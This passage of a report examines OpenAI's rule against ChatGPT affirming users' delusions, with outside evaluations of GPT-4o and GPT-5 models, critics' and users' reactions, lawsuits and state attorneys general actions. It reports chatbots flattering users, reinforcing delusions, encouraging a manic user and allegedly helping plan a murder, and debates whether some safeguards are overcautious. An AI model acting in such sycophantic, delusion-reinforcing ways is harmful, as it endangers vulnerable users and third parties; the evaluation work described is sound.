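One of OpenAI's safety improvements covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, not delusions. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which OpenAI published on 14 May, describes training ChatGPT to notice risks that emerge gradually. It also introduces "safety summaries", short notes that carry a serious warning sign from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and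 self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. OpenAI named biology and cybersecurity as possible next areas. Delusions would also be an obvious candidate, since they can build up over weeks.

### Independent tests

Most outside tests use simulated users. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench has one language model play a suggestible person for 20 turns while another model answers, and GPT-5 grades the answers for behaviours such as pushback, flattery and reinforcing delusions. In the summer of 2025, before the October update, GPT-5 was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o on this test.

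Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, including Paech, adapted this method in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). They used 14 opening prompts on topics such as conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience. They ran each prompt on GPT-4o and GPT-5, through both the ChatGPT website and the API that developers use. Two research assistants graded every reply in the resulting 56 conversations.

On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as GPT-5, after weighting for severity. But GPT-5 showed only slightly more good behaviour. It was still sycophantic, rarely pushed back, and referred users to outside help about as often as GPT-4o. This behaviour is close to the minimum that OpenAI's rule requires, since the rule does not require pushback. The study compares GPT-4o with GPT-5, so it cannot isolate the effect of the October update. The two graders also agreed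 only moderately.

Kirgis and colleagues also found a problem that affects nearly all other tests. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. When the researchers tested the same API model two months apart, its behaviour reversed completely. API results may therefore be a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves, and older results may not reflect how the same model behaves today.

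The most informative test of a model released after the rule uses real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, most about 20 messages long, from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and asked for the next reply. They repeated this at the user's next message, again using the original transcript, so a model's own replies never changed the conversation. GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 behaviours. Four of these, including endorsing a delusion, make up a "delusional" category.

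GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, scored 15.6 per cent in that category, compared with 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o. The chatbots' original replies scored 86.2 per cent, but the researchers had picked those excerpts because they contained harmful behaviour, so GPT-4o's new replies are the fairer comparison. GPT-5.4 also did better on romantic and other relationship-related behaviour, scoring 11.1 per cent compared with GPT-4o's 36.0 per cent.

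Newer models do not always do better. The older GPT-4 Turbo scored 32.3 per cent in the delusional category, better than GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 per cent. Moore and colleagues found no reliable link between delusion-related behaviour and a model's size, release date or use of reasoning. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's deliberate training explains GPT-5.4's results, although the test cannot separate the effect of that training from the effects of other changes to the model.

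Behaviour still got worse in longer conversations. In *DelusionEval*, 100 extra messages of earlier conversation raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for similar behaviour earlier in the chat. With 350 extra messages, far fewer than in Brooks's conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent.

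These figures may make GPT-5.4 look worse than it is, because it had to continue conversations that had already gone wrong with other models, mostly GPT-4o. It might not have let them get that far. The automated judge matched human labels only 77.9 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 through the API rather than in ChatGPT, where OpenAI offered it as a reasoning model and used the Instant models for quick everyday replies. There is less outside evidence on the Instant models, though *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* cites simulations in which GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises.

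There is even less evidence from ordinary use. In their earlier study of 19 people's chat logs, Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 continued to show sycophancy and delusions, but it accounted for only 11.8 per cent of the chats, too few to compare it with GPT-4o. Larger audits are possible with access to a company's records. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. Ash failed far more often on published tests about suicide and self-harm than in real use, where its full set of safeguards was also running. Nobody outside OpenAI has done a similar audit of ChatGPT for delusions, because only OpenAI has the conversations needed.

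## How did clinicians, critics, users and authorities respond?

The first commentators on the October 2025 text broadly approved of it. The harsher disputes were about ChatGPT itself, and several began before the rule existed. Critics accused OpenAI of doing too little about delusions, while some users complained that they had lost a companion because of its precautions. By October 2026 nine states were suing the company.

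### Commentary on the text

Within days of the announcement, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the changes as progress. He thought OpenAI's models had a real problem that might justify blunt instructions, and that a clumsy response was better than none. But he worried that the company was mainly protecting itself, and that following accepted practice and avoiding bad publicity would make its models less helpful. He also thought OpenAI focused too much on what happens after the model detects a problem.

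This last criticism applies to only part of the rule. The model can respond to signs of delusion or mania only after they appear, but the ban on affirming ungrounded beliefs applies earlier, as soon as a belief could cause distress. That standard is hard to meet in practice. On Allan Brooks's first day, the model would have had to foresee that a vague idea about time and numbers could harm him.

Mowshowitz's approval also applied only to OpenAI. In the same post he attacked Anthropic for telling its model Claude not to let users become emotionally attached to it. He argued that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already one of the least sycophantic models, so the instruction would spoil good conversations to prevent a problem that hardly existed. Under the instruction, even a remark like "talking to you helps" counted as a possible sign of dependency. On this view, OpenAI's companion rule corrects the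 faults of particular models. The best argument for making it permanent is that a company can't be sure its next model won't have those faults.

The German technology site heise focused on the sample reply to the user who prefers talking to AIs, which opens by thanking the user for the compliment. heise's *ChatGPT* suggests that OpenAI could have phrased it much more neutrally. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* describes the changes as a shift away from OpenAI's earlier effort to make ChatGPT more human-like. It cites a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that listed "interactions with real people" among ChatGPT's competitors. If that is how OpenAI saw its market, a rule that encourages users to see their friends has a commercial cost. But OpenAI says, as heise also reports, that it doesn't want to keep people engaged for as long as possible.

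### How should a chatbot answer a delusion?

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has seen a sharp rise in cases in which chatbots worsened delusional thinking, according to The Decoder. He wants more research and clear guidelines for managing AI in mental health care. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI often disagreed with one another.

Clinicians have long experience of talking to patients with delusions. A therapist will usually neither agree with the belief nor argue against it, because a flat contradiction can make the patient defensive. Instead, the therapist asks how the patient came to the conclusion, how certain they are and what else might explain it. The model in OpenAI's first newscaster example does something similar when it asks about exceptions. But a therapist knows the patient's history, will see them again and can arrange urgent care if they get worse,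 whereas a chatbot may have only the current conversation to go on.

That difference strengthens the case for referring people to care. The case is strongest for someone having a first episode of psychosis, because they may not have a doctor yet and early treatment tends to work better. But people with delusions often don't believe they are ill, so they may ignore the advice or take it as further proof of a plot.

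Plain disagreement can also be justified. Brooks repeatedly asked whether his discovery was real, and a neutral question would have been a poor answer. OpenAI's rule allows all three approaches, and the reply in its aircraft example combines a denial with a referral. Clinicians have not settled which approach should come first for which people.

### Did OpenAI do enough?

Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years and led product safety there, has been one of its more persistent critics on this subject. On 14 October 2025, about two weeks before the rule appeared, Sam Altman announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic conversations for verified adults. Adler responded in an essay, which DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He recalls that OpenAI had earlier withheld erotica because some users were becoming intensely attached to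 chatbots and the company had no safe way to manage it. He argues that Altman gave little evidence that this had changed, and that OpenAI should prove it before lifting the restriction.

OpenAI's test results of 27 October were a partial answer but did not satisfy Adler, who asked in an interview published by GMX what ordinary people could do except "take the AI companies at their word". Later system cards and outside tests partly address his objection, but no outsider has audited ordinary ChatGPT conversations for delusions.

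Adler has also suggested changes beyond the wording of replies, including moving users from very long conversations into new ones, raising the threshold for follow-up questions, using classifiers to detect trouble, and having support staff ready to respond. Moving users into new conversations would directly address the way a long conversation reinforces itself. Raising the threshold for follow-up questions conflicts with OpenAI's examples, several of which end with a question that invites the user to continue.

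### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Other users thought OpenAI had already done too much. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought the older model back. Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models people relied on. He added that OpenAI did not want the AI to reinforce delusions in users who were fragile and prone to them.

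The next protest came in September, when OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations away from GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied on 28 September in a post that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. Turley said that the routing worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. He said the aim was to give answers "aligned with our Model Spec", but the Spec did not yet contain a rule on delusions.

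Turley explained how the system worked, but users were objecting to the loss of choice. Someone who had selected GPT-4o could receive an answer from a different model in the middle of a conversation about grief or loneliness, and might not know unless they asked. The complaint has some merit, because any detector for a rare condition will flag many people who are well. But a person in a manic episode is badly placed to judge whether they need protection, which is a good reason not to let users switch it off. User preference is also an unreliable guide here, since people in OpenAI's own A/B test had preferred the flattering April version of GPT-4o.

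Some users told The New York Times that the safer model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". These options are compatible with the October rules, which allow warmth but restrict what the model may confirm and what kind of relationship it may encourage. The options don't help users who were attached to GPT-4o in particular.

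On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Developers could still use the model through the API. The rule did not require the retirement, and OpenAI retired several other models the same day, including GPT-5 Instant, whose improved results it had announced alongside the rule. But the retirement ended the argument about routing for users who had protested in September, because they could no longer select GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

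OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of the replacements. It made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational in January, then "more measured and grounded" in February. In March it introduced GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer unnecessary caveats, in response to user feedback. The same tone can seem too cold to one user and too agreeable to another, so some of this back and forth is probably unavoidable.

### The lawsuits

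On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California state courts. Some of the plaintiffs are relatives of people who died by suicide. Others survived delusions that they blame on GPT-4o. Tech Justice Law's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) lists the consequences as involuntary commitment, debt and damage to their professional reputations. Brooks, one of the plaintiffs, claims that ChatGPT was a useful tool for more than two years and then changed without warning, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

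Another plaintiff is Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin with no psychiatric history. In Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he alleges that GPT-4o convinced him he had found a way to travel faster than light. He sent it 1,460 messages over two days in May 2025, about one every two minutes. He later spent a total of 63 days in psychiatric hospitals, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

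Irwin's lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. They say a design is defective under California law if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. They also claim that OpenAI failed to warn users. These are strict liability claims, so Irwin doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI was careless. He does have to show that the design was a substantial factor in his illness, which is harder because chat logs alone can't establish the cause. The psychiatrist's diagnosis therefore matters a great deal to his case.

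Some of his other evidence is weaker. Irwin's mother gave ChatGPT the transcripts and asked it to assess what had gone wrong. It listed failures, including escalating the story and not bringing Irwin back to reality sooner, which are close to what the October rule prohibits. But if ChatGPT agrees too readily with users, it may also have been too quick to accept that it had failed Irwin.

The lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations, since OpenAI's software already blocks requests for copyrighted text. Under the Model Spec, ChatGPT should never quit a conversation about mental health, but this advice is hard to defend for a man who has been awake for days and is writing every two minutes. An enforced pause might serve him better than ending the conversation or letting it continue.

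Irwin's complaint also cites the Model Spec. His lawyers describe it as "designed to prevent the very harms at issue", but argue that OpenAI rushed it to meet GPT-4o's launch date and left contradictions in it. For example, the model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but also had to "assume best intentions" and could not ask users what they meant. The lawyers list these "conflicting programming directives" among the design defects. This argument fits a suicide case better than Irwin's, because he stated his beliefs openly.

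The October rule came too late for Irwin to accuse OpenAI of breaking it, but he could use it to argue that a safer design had been possible all along. OpenAI could reply that it wrote the rule in response to evidence it did not have in May, although its leaders had been receiving strange emails from users since March.

Later lawsuits extend the claims, in one case to mania. According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), Michael Lines told GPT-4o during a manic episode that he believed he was Jesus Christ. He alleges that the model encouraged him before he attempted suicide. OpenAI responded that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026).

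Some lawsuits concern harm to third parties. In December 2025 OpenAI faced a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself in Connecticut. The plaintiffs allege that he was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated the delusions of her former boyfriend, who then harassed her. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes her claim that OpenAI designed the model "to never say no". A suit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him. OpenAI appears to have written its rule with the user's own distress in mind, but a user may be content with a delusion that endangers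 someone else.

Courts have made procedural decisions in these cases. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 of the California suits and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists Brooks's suit among the cases. On 13 April, a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss a suit by Soelberg's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains that OpenAI had argued that the family was already suing over the deaths in state court. Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anyone's delusions.

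### State attorneys general

A group of state Attorneys General (2025) first set out their demands about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" in a letter to OpenAI and 12 other companies on 9 December 2025. They use "delusional" to mean an output that is false or likely to mislead, including one in which the chatbot presents itself as human, whereas OpenAI's rule is about what the user believes. The two problems often occur together, and the letter quotes a chatbot that told a user, "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'".

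The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to 16 safeguards by 16 January 2026. OpenAI could cite the Model Spec in response to the first, which calls for a written policy on such outputs. Most of the others concern how a company runs its business, so no rule for a model could satisfy them. The officials want independent audits, permanent on-screen warnings, a way to recall a dangerous model, and notices to users who may have been exposed to harmful outputs. They also want companies to keep revenue decisions separate from safety decisions, a request directly relevant to OpenAI's decision to release the April 2025 update.

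In June 2026, Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and asked the court to hold Altman personally liable. The same month, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating and took the concerns seriously.

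Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite several harms, including encouraging paranoia and delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and failing to discourage violence. They present sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of making users dependent.

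If a state accused OpenAI of deception, the Model Spec could play a different role than it does in Irwin's case. If OpenAI tells the public that its models should not confirm delusions, the state can compare that statement with what ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI's best defence would be that it also admits in the Model Spec that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document.
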